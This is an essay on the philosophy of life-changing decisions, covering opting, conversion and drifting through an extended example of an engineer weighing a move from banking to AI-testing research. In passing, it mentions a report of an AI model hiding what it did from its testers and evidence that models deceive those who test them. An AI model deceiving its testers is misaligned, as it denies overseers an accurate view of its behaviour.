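Switching scores higher than staying when 9 − 5*w* is greater than 6, or when *w* is below 0.6. If she gives both selves equal weight, switching scores 6.5 and she should take the job. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.7, switching scores 5.5 and she should stay.

This assumes that she is sure to change. Suppose her values will change only with probability *p*, and that otherwise she will still value the new job at 4. Switching then scores 4 + 5*p*(1 − *w*). With equal weights, she should switch only if *p* is above 0.8. Even if she gave her present self no weight, *p* would have to be above 0.4. Sometimes the weight makes no difference. If she expected to value the new job at only 5 after changing, switching would score 5 − *w* even if she were sure to change, which is less than staying at every weight.

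Where the weight does matter, somebody has to set it. Pettigrew thinks a person has duties to her other selves and so can't ignore them, but he concedes in Open for Debate that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". In the book, according to Strohmaier and Messerli, he lets a person give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and values. They doubt that such considerations will always yield a definite number, and point out that some look more like ethics than decision theory.

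The guidance also has an awkward result. If a later self counts for less the more her values differ from the present ones, the engineer's later self counts least when a job would change her most. Pettigrew, in a post on OUPblog, calls this danger parochialism. A person who decides this way stays within a small circle of values close to her own, although she can see that many others are legitimate. Giving full weight to any later self, however different, is no safer. The engineer would then have to join any sect that could reliably make its members adore it, because their adoration alone would give it a score of 9 or 10.

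The post has examples for and against giving weight to one's future values. If only his present values counted, someone who loves Disney World would pay a lot today for a year's pass that starts when he is eighty. That seems a waste, since he can expect to have lost interest by then. But someone on the left who must write an unchangeable will now, and who expects to drift to the right as he ages, does not want his older self to decide where the money goes. People apparently do not give their future values the same weight in every decision, and it is hard to say that they should.

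The numbers may also not be on the same scale. In decision theory, the zero point and unit of a utility scale are usually set by convention, as they are for temperature, so averaging the utilities of two selves may be like averaging a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one. If the engineer's later self uses units twice as large as her present self's, the 9 becomes 18 on the present scale. If they are half as large, it becomes 4.5, switching scores 4.5 − 0.5*w*, and she should stay at the bank whatever the weight. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a similar objection to averaging the utilities of different parents. Strohmaier and Messerli report Pettigrew's answer that comparing one's own selves is easier than comparing different people, since a person knows her past mind better than she knows even a close friend's.

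Pettigrew discusses several ways to make the selves' scales comparable. A zero-one rule would set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but this treats someone with mild preferences and a fanatic as though they cared equally. It seems better to look for fixed points, things the engineer will value as much after the change as before, and measure everything else against them. A week without toothache might be one, or her sister's good health. Most people who change careers keep plenty of such points. A complete gestalt switch would leave few or none, so the method becomes less reliable as a decision comes closer to Ullmann-Margalit's description of opting.

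Chang's and Pettigrew's views may also be closer than they look. If the engineer's 4 for switching already reflects everything she knows about her later satisfaction, defenders of present preferences can object that she counts that satisfaction twice by averaging the 4 with the 9. To use Pettigrew's method properly, she has to score the new job by her present values alone and bring in her later self separately. And since her present self chooses the weight, what she expects to feel later affects the outcome only as far as she now allows, much as on Chang's view. The weighting mainly adds clarity, because the engineer knows that her decision depends on whether she sets *w* above or below 0.6, and she can ask herself whether she would defend her choice of weight to the person she might become.

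### Asking which life is better

Sunstein proposes that people decide whether to opt by asking what would make their lives better. Their preferences cannot settle the matter if they would prefer different things depending on whether they opt. What would make their lives better depends on what welfare is. Sunstein mentions pleasure, a sense of purpose, and psychological richness, by which psychologists mean a variety of experiences and perspectives, including ones that change what a person values.

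If there is a fact about which life is better for the engineer, it does not depend on either of her rationality bases, and she could be mistaken about it both now and later. Such a fact would answer the argument directly by providing a third standard with the authority that the two bases lack. It would also explain why the adoring member of the sect seems to have gone wrong, which preferences alone do not explain. Chang mentions a related idea, a "master" utility function belonging to an ideal self who knows all the facts and can rank a person's various sets of preferences.

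The difficulty returns when the parts of welfare conflict. The engineer's friends lose sleep over their work but would probably say they have a stronger sense of purpose. If her present self cares more about calm and her later self more about purpose, they will disagree about which life is better, and Sunstein's question helps only if one of them is right. Parenthood is a well-known example. Strohmaier and Messerli cite research in which parents' life satisfaction fell, on average, and stayed lower for several years, and a survey in which about a fifth of parents regretted having children. If both findings are right, many parents are less satisfied than before but don't regret having children. Sunstein admits that the right conception of welfare may be hard to find, but thinks it is what we should look for.

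His question also leaves out good reasons the engineer might have that aren't about her own welfare. She might take the new job because she thinks it would protect other people, and accept that her own life would be a little worse.

### Can anyone justify a framework from within?

Ullmann-Margalit made another argument in the 2006 version that is not in the Berlin text. Reasons belong to some framework of basic principles. A person would need reasons from outside the framework to justify it, and there are none. Nobody can justify deduction without using deduction, and moral reasons cannot persuade a person to be moral if she does not already accept some. Ullmann-Margalit concluded, as quoted by Ben-Menahem, that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". This would be true however much a person knew about her future self. It recalls the suggestion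 she made with Morgenbesser almost thirty years earlier, that picking may lie at the core of what we are.

Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions without much reasoning, but she denies that they have to. She says the argument treats a person's beliefs as a deductive system, like Euclid's geometry, in which everything follows from axioms that nobody can prove within the system. Real beliefs have no such order. There is no agreed way to count them or make them all explicit, and people are often wrong about which of them are fundamental. The engineer, for example, may regard professional seniority as one of her deepest values and find within a month of giving it up that she doesn't miss it.

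Ben-Menahem compares changing one's values to changing a scientific theory. Scientists test a theory by its consequences, rather than deriving it from something more certain, and amend or replace it when it keeps failing. Similarly, Ben-Menahem points out, people who lose faith in communism or in life on a kibbutz usually see where it has led, find the result unacceptable, and only then ask what was wrong with the principles. Even in a deductive system, one could reject an axiom because of what follows from it.

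Ben-Menahem anticipates an objection to this. Calling a result unacceptable is already a value judgement, so the critic must be relying on some part of the framework she is criticising. Ben-Menahem sees no reason why that should make the criticism irrational. A communist who is appalled by the labour camps can appeal to the concern for the oppressed that made her a communist. She needs some values to do this, but they don't have to be beyond question.

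Ben-Menahem also draws on the philosopher Hili Razinsky, who considers ambivalence a normal part of rational belief. People doubt their beliefs, and they also doubt those doubts. Mathematicians wavered over Euclid's parallel postulate for centuries before some of them, without outside prompting, tried geometries that dropped it. If the engineer is already torn between the things she values at the bank and the things her friends value, her present base already contains part of the next one. The new job will then change how strongly she holds some of her existing values, and the break between her old and new selves will be less complete than Ullmann-Margalit supposed.

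This seems to me the wrong place to stop, though, because Ben-Menahem's examples are mostly of people who gave up a way of life after living it.

 

Someone deciding whether to enter one can see such consequences only in other people's lives. The engineer can study what has become of her two friends and ask whether she would accept the same result for herself. That gives her reasons, though she has less to go on than the disillusioned communist had.

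The framework argument also covers less than it first appears to. Ullmann-Margalit applied it to the canons of morality, logic and rationality. In the Berlin text she had placed opting below that level and written that a person's canons need not change at all. An engineer who leaves a bank for a research group keeps using the same logic and most of the same morality. Even if nobody can justify those canons, the engineer can use them to think about her job.

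### Optimal, reasonable or not mad

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that there is a rational way to opt, but she did not conclude that people who opt are irrational. A person can be irrational about something only if there is a rational way to do it. She also distinguished three senses of "rational", from strongest to weakest: optimal, reasonable and not mad. She challenged the idea that opting can be optimal, but thought it obvious that people who opt need not be mad. Apart from recommending the small-step strategy where it is available, she left open whether they can be reasonable. The OUPblog post on her essay likewise treats reasonable opting as a hope that nobody has yet explained in detail.

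Given these replies, opting can be optimal in a limited sense. If the engineer has informed herself as Chang recommends, one option may be best by her present preferences, which is all that "optimal" means in standard theory. But often no option is best by the standards of both selves. There is one if the two selves agree, or if the same option wins at every weight. With scores of 6, 4 and 9 there isn't, and more research into the job won't change that.

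Being reasonable requires less, and the replies help to show what. The engineer should talk to people who made the move, including some who regretted it, and allow for surprises she cannot name. She should know roughly how much weight she is giving to the person she may become, and be ready to defend it. She should also look at where the new values have led the people who hold them. If she does all this, she has good reasons for her decision, though they do not compel it. Her decision would not be reasonable if she ignored her later self completely, or if she took the job only because she was sure to end up loving it.

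In an ordinary decision, two people with the same information and values should usually reach the same verdict unless the options tie, but here they can reach different ones. If the engineer gives her two selves equal weight and takes the job, a colleague with identical scores who gives his present self a weight of 0.7 will stay at the bank, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake.

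## Converting: when no other course seems open

The engineer who takes the job and the colleague who stays at the bank both believe they had a choice. If the engineer had instead converted, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, she would have felt that she had none. Suppose she reads a report one evening about an AI model that hid what it was doing from the people testing it, and reads about little else for the next two weeks. When the offer arrives, she knows that the job will change her life, but she has nothing to weigh because staying at the bank no longer seems possible. A year later, she is ashamed of the twelve years she spent there.

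### The marks of a conversion

In the Berlin text, Ullmann-Margalit distinguished converting by two features. The person feels compelled, so she does not believe she is choosing between viable alternatives, and she comes to see her previous life as wrong or wicked. Someone who opts may still think well of the life she turned down, and even miss it. A convert's old life also remains part of her story, but she sees it as something she was right to escape.

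The sense of compulsion matters more for the definition than condemnation of the old life, because it separates converting from opting at the moment of decision. Converts may condemn the old life only later, and Ullmann-Margalit described such condemnation as typical rather than universal. If the engineer felt she had to leave but still thought of banking as honest work, she would be a less typical convert.

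St Paul's conversion has both marks. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* (Faulkner, 2019) retells the story from Acts. Paul, then called Saul, was travelling to Damascus to arrest followers of Jesus when a light flashed around him and a voice asked why he was persecuting the speaker. He got up blind, regained his sight with the help of a Christian named Ananias, and began to preach the faith he had set out to suppress. He later wrote that he preached because "necessity is laid upon me", and that he did not deserve to be called an apostle because he had persecuted the church.

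Tolstoy is harder to classify. Ullmann-Margalit asked whether he was opting when he left home to live among the peasants, and suspected that on a closer look he would turn out to be a convert. In *A Confession*, written in his early fifties, he looked back with disgust on his years as a soldier, landowner and celebrated novelist. But he went on living mainly on the family estate for some thirty years, and left it for good only in 1910, days before he died. He evidently found it possible to live for decades in a way he condemned, so if he ever felt that he had no alternative to leaving, it was probably only at the end.

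Conversions need not be religious. Ullmann-Margalit quoted William James, who thought that love, ambition, greed, revenge or patriotism could cause one, and she added conversions to and from communism. In a note to *Big Decisions* she cited the memoirs of Arthur Koestler and Whittaker Chambers. Koestler, a Hungarian-born writer, joined the German Communist Party at the end of 1931 and left it in 1938. He recalled that after he read Marx and Lenin, every question seemed to have an answer, and his earlier doubts seemed to belong to a time of ignorance. Chambers, an American who had worked for Soviet intelligence, also broke with communism in 1938 and became a Christian.

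The psychologist Edwin Starbuck used the term "counter-conversion" for a conversion away from religion. As in any other conversion, the person feels that she cannot stay and regards her years of belief as a mistake. Many people lose a faith without experiencing this. Tolstoy tells of an acquaintance who knelt to pray one night on a hunting trip, as he had done since childhood. His elder brother watched him and asked whether he still did that. The man never prayed again. Tolstoy compared the brother's remark to a finger pushing a wall that was ready to fall by its own weight. The man had already drifted out of his faith before that night, and the question made him notice.

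Heine and Mahler changed their religion without converting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. Heine called his certificate of baptism an entry ticket to European culture. Mahler became a Catholic in 1897, shortly before the Vienna Court Opera appointed him, and nothing suggests that he had come to think Judaism wicked. He might still have said that he had no choice, since the court would not give the post to a Jew. In *How Free Does The Will Need To Be?*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1986) explains how this kind of "I had to" differs from Paul's. When other people threaten or force someone into acting, she acts only to protect something she needs, and the act itself may have little to do with anything she cares about. Nobody threatened Mahler, but his case is similar. He was baptized because others had made it a condition of the conducting he cared about, whereas Paul cared about the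 preaching itself.

### Reasons, causes and motives

Ullmann-Margalit expected reasons to guide people who opt, but thought causes and motives typically "have the upper hand" when people convert. She took causes to operate on the physical level, motives on the psychological level and reasons on the logical level. When the engineer converts, the causes might include several sleepless nights, and the motives a wish to be more like her two friends. Her reasons would include the evidence that AI models sometimes deceive the people who test them. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that the study of human decision-making covers opting but not conversion, which is open to "almost any approach but the cognitive".

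Koestler would have agreed. His essay on his years as a communist begins, "A faith is not acquired by reasoning." Yet he then describes how, during the Depression, producers destroyed food to keep prices up while people went hungry. That was a reason to look for another economic system, whether or not it justified joining the Communist Party.

Reasons can themselves make people feel they have no choice, so the feeling does not show that reasons were absent. Someone who follows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number cannot then decide to believe that there is one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, writes more generally that reason "necessitates assent and leaves no room for individual choice". Reasons, causes and motives can also be present together. The engineer may be short of sleep, long for her friends' approval and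 have read the evidence correctly, all at the same time.

A defender of Ullmann-Margalit could reply that proofs compel belief, whereas a convert feels compelled to act. Someone may accept the whole report on the deceptive model and still see several things she could do about it. The reply is fair, so we need to ask whether reasoning about what to do can also end with only one course open.

### Reasoning that ends in "I must"

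Williams thought it can. Deliberation usually ends in a conclusion about what one should do, or simply will do, but sometimes it ends in "I must". Williams held that such conclusions depend on what the particular person wants and need not be moral, whereas Kant had explained them by a moral law that holds whatever a person wants. In Williams's view, they rest on projects so essential to the person that, roughly, she would have no reason to go on if she gave them up. When she says "I must", she means that she cannot intentionally do anything else once she has taken everything into account, including the deliberation itself. She is expressing an intention rather than reporting a limit on her powers, and she can take full responsibility for what she does.

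This makes it hard to separate opting from converting. Suppose the engineer spends a month comparing the two jobs and finds that she could not bear to keep processing payments while a danger she might help to reduce was growing. She was opting in the first week, when both jobs were viable alternatives. By the fourth week only one was, so she looks like a convert, even though she was reasoning the whole time.

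Not every "I can't" has this standing. Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), explains Williams's distinction between psychological and moral incapacity, where "moral" covers anything that expresses a person's character. A writer who knows that she never finishes a paper a month early has a psychological incapacity. She takes it as a given when she deliberates and plans around it, much as she would plan around a broken leg. A moral incapacity is instead a conclusion that a person reaches through deliberation, and it can be a discovery. In Altshuler's example, a constable asks a butler whether his master is at home. The butler has always been honest, but some honest people could lie for an employer, and he learns that he cannot when the constable asks.

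Many converts report no deliberation, and Williams allowed for this. It is enough that the person could have reached the conclusion by reasoning from dispositions she already had. The philosopher Craig Taylor objected with the example of a revolutionary who decides, after careful thought, to shoot a man who has betrayed his group, and then cannot pull the trigger. All the revolutionary's reasoning favoured shooting, but he may hold other values from which he could have reasoned to the opposite conclusion. If so, his refusal expresses his character as much as his plan did.

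Even Paul may fit this description. Faulkner sees no overlap between what Paul cared about before and after his conversion. But Paul wrote that he had persecuted the church out of religious zeal. If he came to believe on the road to Damascus that Jesus spoke with God's authority, the same zeal gave him a reason to preach. His response to the vision was reasoned, even if the vision itself may have been poor evidence. The danger in this defence is that such reasoning is easy to invent afterwards. To defend the engineer in the same way, we would want some sign that she cared about other people's safety before the fortnight in which she read about AI.

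Frankfurt describes a kind of necessity that depends less on deliberation. David Hume wrote that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but he thinks anyone who had it would be mad. He thinks something would be wrong even with a person who weighed the two and chose the scratch, because the choice should not have required any thought. For most people, choosing to destroy the world is unthinkable, meaning they could not bring themselves to do it even if they had the power.

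According to Frankfurt, what people cannot bring themselves to do depends on what they cannot help caring about. He calls the most important form of this caring "love", and its object can be a person, a group, a tradition or an ideal. Anything can cause love, and people do not arrive at it by reasoning. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, not the other way round. But once people love something, their love gives them reasons to act, so a parent has reason to do whatever helps the child.

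Frankfurt also thinks that Williams has the order backwards. On Frankfurt's view, most people want worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. They do not need projects to give them a reason for living. The disagreement matters for converts because it is about what their "I must" rests on. On Williams's view, the engineer's "must" rests on a project, which Frankfurt's view allows may itself rest on a love for which she has no reasons.

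If Frankfurt is right, Ullmann-Margalit's claim holds for one stage of a conversion. Perhaps the engineer began to care about what AI might do to future generations when her sister had a baby. The birth caused this concern but was not an argument for it. Once she has the concern, though, her skill at finding faults in software is a reason for her to test AI models.

### When the feeling misleads

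The words traditionally attributed to Luther, "Here I stand, I can do no other," have given this kind of inability some prestige. Bauer, Varga and Mieth (2017) note in *Dimensions of Practical Necessity* that philosophers often read them as revealing especially forceful reasons. According to *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity*, being unable to act otherwise seems to "lend some added weight" to a decision.

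The feeling probably does not always deserve this weight. Suppose the engineer converts at a weekend course on the dangers of AI. She sleeps four hours a night. Everyone she meets has changed careers or is about to, and the people she most admires are also the people who hire. By Sunday evening she cannot imagine returning to the bank. She may be too tired to think of alternatives, and too embarrassed to mention the ones she does think of. Her feeling may be sincere and still result from social pressure. Faulkner cites a review by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt as evidence that such pressure changes people's private judgements as well as their outward behaviour.

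Frankfurt might still call the engineer free. In his view, a person's will is free when she is moved by the desires she wants to be moved by, whatever caused them, and after the weekend the engineer may be wholehearted. This is a plausible account of freedom, and it explains why a convert can accept responsibility for a step she felt unable to avoid. But it leaves open whether she has good grounds for her new beliefs, since she can be free in this sense and still have been talked into them.

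Koestler's history supports the same doubt. If he converted both into communism and out of it, he felt each time that no other course was open, even though he reached opposite conclusions. He had good reason to change his mind, since between 1931 and 1938 he had learned about the Moscow trials and the arrests of people he knew. This knowledge made the second conversion better founded than the first, but he could not have known that from the feeling alone.

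Altshuler illustrates this with a man who cannot refuse his beloved anything, even when she asks him to embezzle from the orphanage he runs. A year later he finds her demanding and sees how much every penny matters to the children. He now sees his inability to refuse her as a weakness and is trying to overcome it. Altshuler concludes that people who know they can turn against what once compelled them should also doubt what compels them now. This applies especially to a convert who condemns her former life. She believes that she was badly wrong for years, possibly without suspecting it, so she has more reason than most people to think it could happen again.

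Even Luther may have had another course open to him. He is supposed to have added "God help me", and the philosopher Ton van den Beld argues that a man who literally could do nothing else would need no help in doing it. On this reading, Luther was standing by a principle he had chosen to uphold. But he may have been asking for help with the consequences, which for a condemned heretic could have included death.

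### Triggers and ambivalence

A conversion may begin with something other than a reason and still leave room for reasoning later. The philosopher Menachem Fisch developed this idea to address the problem of how anyone can criticise her basic standards using those same standards. As Ben-Menahem explains his account, something from outside, not necessarily an argument, first unsettles the person. She then goes through a period of ambivalence, sometimes a long one, in which her commitment to her old standards weakens. She can then compare the old framework with a new one and assess both rationally.

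In his memoir *Witness*, Chambers describes watching his small daughter eat in her high chair. He noticed her ear, and it struck him that only design could have produced anything so intricate. He did not want the thought and pushed it away, but he never quite forgot it. He left the party some years later. The thought is a weak argument for God's existence, since natural selection can account for ears. But on Fisch's view, it only had to loosen Chambers's hold on his old certainties, and whether his change of mind was justified depends on the thinking he did afterwards. By the same standard, the engineer's conversion should be judged by the thinking that followed, whether it began with an alarming film or a careful report.

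Ben-Menahem accepts that outside triggers can help, but denies that people need them. Her main counterexample is Einstein. Newton's physics had two concepts of mass. Inertial mass is how strongly a body resists a change in its motion, and gravitational mass determines the force of attraction between bodies. The two were always equal, which puzzled Newton, but he treated it as a coincidence. More than two centuries later, Einstein imagined a man in free fall and realised that the man would not feel his own weight. He inferred that gravity and inertia must be closely connected, which led him to the general theory of relativity. Ben-Menahem knows of no outside event that prompted him. The puzzle had been in Newton's theory from the start, like the old doubts about Euclid's parallel postulate.

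This shows that people can overturn a theory from within. It tells us less about conversions, because Einstein seems to have kept his scientific standards, including his distrust of unexplained coincidences, and used them against Newton's theory. Fisch's problem is hardest when the standards themselves change, and Ben-Menahem grants that this may be Fisch's deeper concern. In ordinary life it can also be hard to say what counts as an outside influence. Chambers must have seen his daughter's ear every day, and we probably can't know whether the ear or his own growing doubts started the change.

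The period of ambivalence seems more important than the source of the trigger. During that period, both lives look possible to the person, and she can weigh the reasons for each. The engineer who converts over a weekend has had almost no such time beforehand, but she may have it afterwards. Paul, for example, spent three days in Damascus without sight, food or drink, according to Acts. By his own account, he then waited three years before going to Jerusalem to meet Peter.

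### Opting disguised as conversion

At the end of the Berlin text, Ullmann-Margalit speculated about people who cannot bear this ambivalence. She suggested that people find opting situations hard to face because they are rare and demanding and there is little experience to draw on. One way to avoid facing such a situation is to arrange matters, without quite admitting it, so that the decision resembles a conversion. The person directs her attention so that one option comes to seem inevitable and overshadows the rest, instead of weighing the reasons on both sides.

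The engineer might do this after three weeks of making lists. She stops reading sceptics and rings only the friend who is happiest about the move. When her manager wants to discuss a promotion, she puts off the meeting. A few days later she tells her sister that she has no choice, and she believes it. She is also relieved, because if she had no choice, she doesn't have to wonder whether she chose correctly.

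Ullmann-Margalit gave no evidence that people do this, and evidence would be hard to collect, since anyone who has done it successfully will sincerely report a conversion. The idea is still plausible, and it casts doubt on some of the cases that Williams's account seems to explain. In both accounts, a person deliberates and concludes "I must". For Williams, though, the conclusion has to survive everything available to the person, and the engineer reached hers by keeping some things out of view. She could find out which kind of "must" she has by meeting her manager and reading the sceptics. If the bank still seems impossible after that, she has discovered something about herself, but if it begins to look possible, she was opting all along.

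### Well-founded and poorly founded conversions

Faulkner is more pessimistic than Williams about justifying a conversion, because he defines conversion more strictly. In a full conversion, the change is involuntary. Beforehand, the person can neither see that the new judgements are true nor reason her way to them, and afterwards the same holds for her old judgements. Faulkner uses an example from the philosopher Michael Lynch, in which Abel believes that the earth is 7,000 years old because he trusts the Bible on such questions, while Cain trusts fossils. Each can defend his method only by relying on it, so Cain cannot reach Abel's view by argument alone.

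Few people who change careers become entirely different people, so the first thing to ask about a conversion is whether anything the person valued beforehand supports it. Faulkner discusses Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow nation. For Crow warriors, courage had meant brave acts in battle, such as striking an enemy with a special stick before defeating him. These acts were no longer possible on the reservation. Guided by a dream about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, Plenty Coups came to see courage as listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their lands. Faulkner treats this as a conversion, but even an old warrior baffled by the new idea of courage could have understood wanting the Crow to survive.

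It also matters whether the person can explain her former life without treating it as mere blindness. Faulkner distinguishes a shared standard, by which someone can compare the old outlook with the new, from a conversion story, in which she says only that she was hugely mistaken and how she came to realise it. Any convert can tell such a story, including one who has joined a sect. The engineer does better if she can say what was good about her work at the bank, in terms her former colleagues would accept, and why she thinks something else matters more.

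Her sense of necessity should also last through a few nights' sleep, some weeks away from the people who share it, and an honest talk with someone who left. She should be able to say what would change her mind. If nothing could, her certainty is weak evidence that she is right.

Finally, a person may be unable to ignore a danger but still have several ways to respond to it. The engineer could test AI models for this research group or another, give part of her bank salary to people who do that work, or study for a year first. Even if she is right that she must help, it doesn't follow that she must sign this contract by Friday.

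## Drifting: a new life by small steps

Suppose instead that the engineer never faces a contract with a deadline. One of her two friends asks for help with some testing software, and she spends a few weekends on it because the problem is interesting. Then she asks the bank for a four-day week so she can keep helping. A year later the research group needs somebody for six months, and she takes unpaid leave. When the group offers her a permanent post, accepting it feels like a formality. She has thought about each step, but never about whether to change her life.

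The engineer has drifted, because she knew that each step was a decision but saw none of them as big. Ullmann-Margalit wrote in the Berlin text that a drifter can see only in retrospect how such steps determined the course of her life. A drifter need not be careless. The engineer may have compared a four-day and a five-day week in detail, including the tax, without asking what the shorter week would lead to. Not every gradual change is drifting, since some people work their way slowly towards a value they have only begun to grasp.

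People can also drift by staying where they are. Someone who puts off having a child for a year, ten years in a row, makes ten small decisions and may find that they add up to a big one. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998 working paper, published in *Ethics* in 1999) suggests that people who procrastinate over such things may see themselves as delegating the decision to their future selves. People who see it that way know they have a big decision to make, so they aren't drifting.

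Ullmann-Margalit's literary example of drifting is Effi Briest, the heroine of Theodor Fontane's novel, who slips into a brief affair with an officer. Years after it has ended, her husband finds the officer's letters, kills him in a duel and divorces her. Ullmann-Margalit thought that Anna Karenina, by contrast, opted for her affair. Effi drifted into hers, but her husband's response ruined her life, and the affair seems to have done little to change her values. The engineer is a better example of drifting into a big change, because she ends up with different values.

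### Careers, marriages and lawbreakers

As evidence that people drift, Ullmann-Margalit draws on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whose *Decision Making* (1977) cites observations of people who entered careers and marriages through a series of small decisions, each committing them a little further. She quotes their remark that this can lock a person in "without his ever having made a definite decision about it". Janis also gave his name to the kind of balance sheet that Phoebe Ellsworth tried to fill in, which a drifter would have no occasion to start.

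Janis and Mann added that lawbreakers often become career criminals in the same way, without ever deciding on a life of crime. Ullmann-Margalit mentioned the study behind this claim without naming it. It was probably the sociologist David Matza's *Delinquency and Drift* (1964), which supports only part of the claim. Matza described young offenders as moving back and forth between conventional life and crime, and putting off commitment to either. He argued that they find delinquency easy to justify once they have broken their ties to the legal order, but that they offend only if they also have the will to commit a crime.

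Most of them evidently drift out again. A textbook from Open Oregon uses Matza's theory to explain how young people can break the law without becoming lifelong criminals. In the 2021 FBI figures it reproduces, offending rises through adolescence, peaks in the twenties and then falls steadily. These figures compare people of different ages in a single year and do not follow anyone over time, but they fit Matza's picture better than the idea that offenders become trapped in crime. People can enter a way of life by small steps and still be able to leave it. Someone who commits a few thefts at fifteen may still be able to return to an ordinary life, but a conviction that puts off employers makes that much harder.

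It is hard to say how common drifting is. *An Investigation of Big Life Decisions*, for example, counts only events in which people consciously chose between options. That rule is sensible for studying decisions, but it leaves out people who changed their lives without noticing a decision big enough to report.

### How the way back closes

A simple calculation shows how a person can lock herself in by steps that each look harmless. Suppose that by the engineer's present values a career at the bank is worth 10 and a career with the research group is worth 8. She moves from one to the other in three steps: the four-day week, the unpaid leave and the permanent post. Each step immediately gives her 0.5 in interesting problems and good company, which she keeps whatever she does later. Each step also reduces the value of going back by 1, because her colleagues take over her projects and her knowledge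 of the bank's systems goes out of date.

If she never starts, she gets 10. If she returns after *n* steps, she gets 10 + 0.5*n* − *n*, or 10 − 0.5*n*. If she finishes, she gets 8 + (3 × 0.5) = 9.5.

| Steps taken | Stay at the bank or return to it | Carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Stopping is better than finishing only before the first step. After one step the two are equally good, and after two finishing is better. If she first reviews her life during the unpaid leave, she will be right to continue, and also right to think that she should never have begun. Her mistake was to notice the gain of 0.5 and overlook the loss of 1, which is easy to do because she enjoys the gain that month and suffers the loss only if she tries to return.

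She loses just 0.5 by drifting here, but she could lose much more. If each step added 2 to the penalty for returning, even a new career worth only 5 could keep her from going back. After three steps, she would get 5.5 by going back and 6.5 by staying, when she could have had 10. With the original penalties, she would do better to return even after the third step if the new career were worth less than 7.

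Psychologists and sociologists have looked for this effect in real commitments. Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, tested a model in which people's commitment to a relationship depends on what they get from it, their best alternative and how much they have invested. The more they have invested, the more they would lose by leaving. In this model, satisfaction depends on how the relationship compares with the person's expectations, so someone can become more committed without becoming any happier.

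For careers, the sociologist Howard Becker proposed in 1960 that people tie themselves to a job through "side bets", investments outside the work itself, such as a pension or a house near the office. The evidence is mixed. *Life's chances and choices*, which compares a successful solicitor with an unsuccessful one, offers some support. But *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) reports that Cohen and Lowenberg found little support when they pooled fifty studies in 1990. They also thought those studies had severe limitations, including in how they measured commitment, so the theory may not have been tested well. Side bets can also keep one person in a job without explaining how committed most employees feel.

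### When her values change too

In the table, the engineer judges everything by the values she began with. Suppose instead that each step lowers the value she gives to banking by 1 and raises the value of research by 1. After three steps, banking is worth 7 to her and research 11. With the 1.5 she gained along the way, she now values the life she has at 12.5 and the life she would have had at 7. By her original values, the two lives were worth 9.5 and 10.

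Changes of this kind seem to be common. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit their new society because their whole social environment is different. A new workplace changes less of a person's surroundings, but the engineer spends most of her waking hours there.

So she may sincerely endorse a life she never chose. Her endorsement gives her a good reason to continue, since the life suits the person she is now. But it doesn't show that she was right to start, because if she had stayed at the bank and kept her old values, she would have endorsed banking just as sincerely.

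The more likely she was to approve of her new life anyway, the weaker her approval is as evidence that it is better. Suppose nine in ten people who drift into a better life come to approve of it, and so do six in ten of those who drift into a worse one. If better and worse were equally likely beforehand, her approval raises the chance that her new life is better to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. Regret would be stronger evidence, because only one in ten of the first group would feel it, compared with four in ten of the second. It would raise the chance that her new life is worse to 80 per cent.

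Her approval is better evidence if she can point to something she learned that explains it. She may have learned that a few days' testing often uncovers dangerous behaviour that a model's developers had missed. Her old self could have recognised that as a reason to do the work. If she can say only that she has grown fond of the life, her approval is weaker evidence, because her old self would have expected that to happen.

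### Carrying on without the sunk-cost fallacy

A drifter can decide to carry on without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to count what one has already spent, and cannot recover, as a reason for continuing. After two steps, and by her original values, the engineer can look forward to 0.5 + 8 = 8.5 if she continues and 10 − 2 = 8 if she returns. Neither figure includes the time she has put in or the pleasure she has already had.

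Suppose she now learns that the research career is worth only 6. Continuing would bring her 6.5, so she should go back. If she stays because two years of effort would otherwise be wasted, she commits the fallacy, since she has spent those two years whatever she does next.

The past still matters where it has changed her prospects, as when training made her better at testing models and time away made her worse at running payment systems. She can separate such changes from sunk costs by imagining a stranger who wakes up in her position, with her skills, savings and values but no memory of acquiring them. Whatever would be best for the stranger is best for the engineer, except where she has promises to keep.

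But the engineer should check her estimate of what she would lose by returning, because people are good at finding reasons to stay. *Life's chances and choices* distinguishes people locked in by the passage of time from people who keep reinvesting in a failing project. But it also finds that rationalising events afterwards did much to keep both solicitors going. The engineer may be treating last year's guess about the bank as a fact. She could ask her old manager what the bank would offer her.

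### Drifters who deceive themselves

An informed spectator may see that a drifter faces a big decision, while the drifter treats it as a small one. Ullmann-Margalit thought that "a case can sometimes be made" for calling this self-deception. On this view, the drifter ignores whatever would show her that her first commitment begins a course that will change her and that she cannot reverse.

The difference between her view and the spectator's isn't enough to show that she is deceiving herself. The spectator may have watched a dozen people go the same way, while she has seen nobody do it. To show self-deception, we would need evidence that she has the relevant information, has a motive for ignoring it, and avoids it in a way she doesn't avoid other unwelcome facts.

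Some of this evidence would be easy to recognise in the engineer's case. She knows what became of her two friends. She would warn a colleague that six months with the group might change him, but says that for her it is just six months. She studies every clause of the leave agreement except the one about what happens to her grade. When her sister asks whether she is leaving banking, she snaps and changes the subject. She tells everyone she will be back in the spring, but has let her professional membership lapse. Any one of these might have an innocent explanation, but together they would be hard to explain away. But if she was astonished when somebody pointed out where she was heading, and then sat down to think about it, she had probably just not noticed.

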